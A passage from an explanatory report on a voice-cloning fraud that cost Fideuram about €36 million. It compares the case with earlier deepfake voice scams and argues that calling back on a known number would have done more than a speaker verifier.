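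Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted other banks. One Chinese bank immediately returned €40 million, according to Il Post, and more came back from Portugal, but about €36 million is still missing. Neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation. A day later, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reported two more cases at Italian banks, involving €24 million and €2 million.

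The cloned voice deceived a person, and neither Reuters nor Il Post mentions a voice verifier. The best-known earlier frauds also deceived people. A British energy executive sent €220,000 in 2019, and an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25 million in 2024. Kamel and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that weaknesses in voice authentication are no longer theoretical, but the fraudsters did not have to pass an automated check in either case.

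A speaker verifier might not have helped Fideuram. A good clone of the lawyer's voice could well have passed it. Molesini ordered the transfers himself, so a check on his voice would have correctly accepted him. Calling the lawyer or the chief executive back on a known number would have had a better chance of exposing the fraud.
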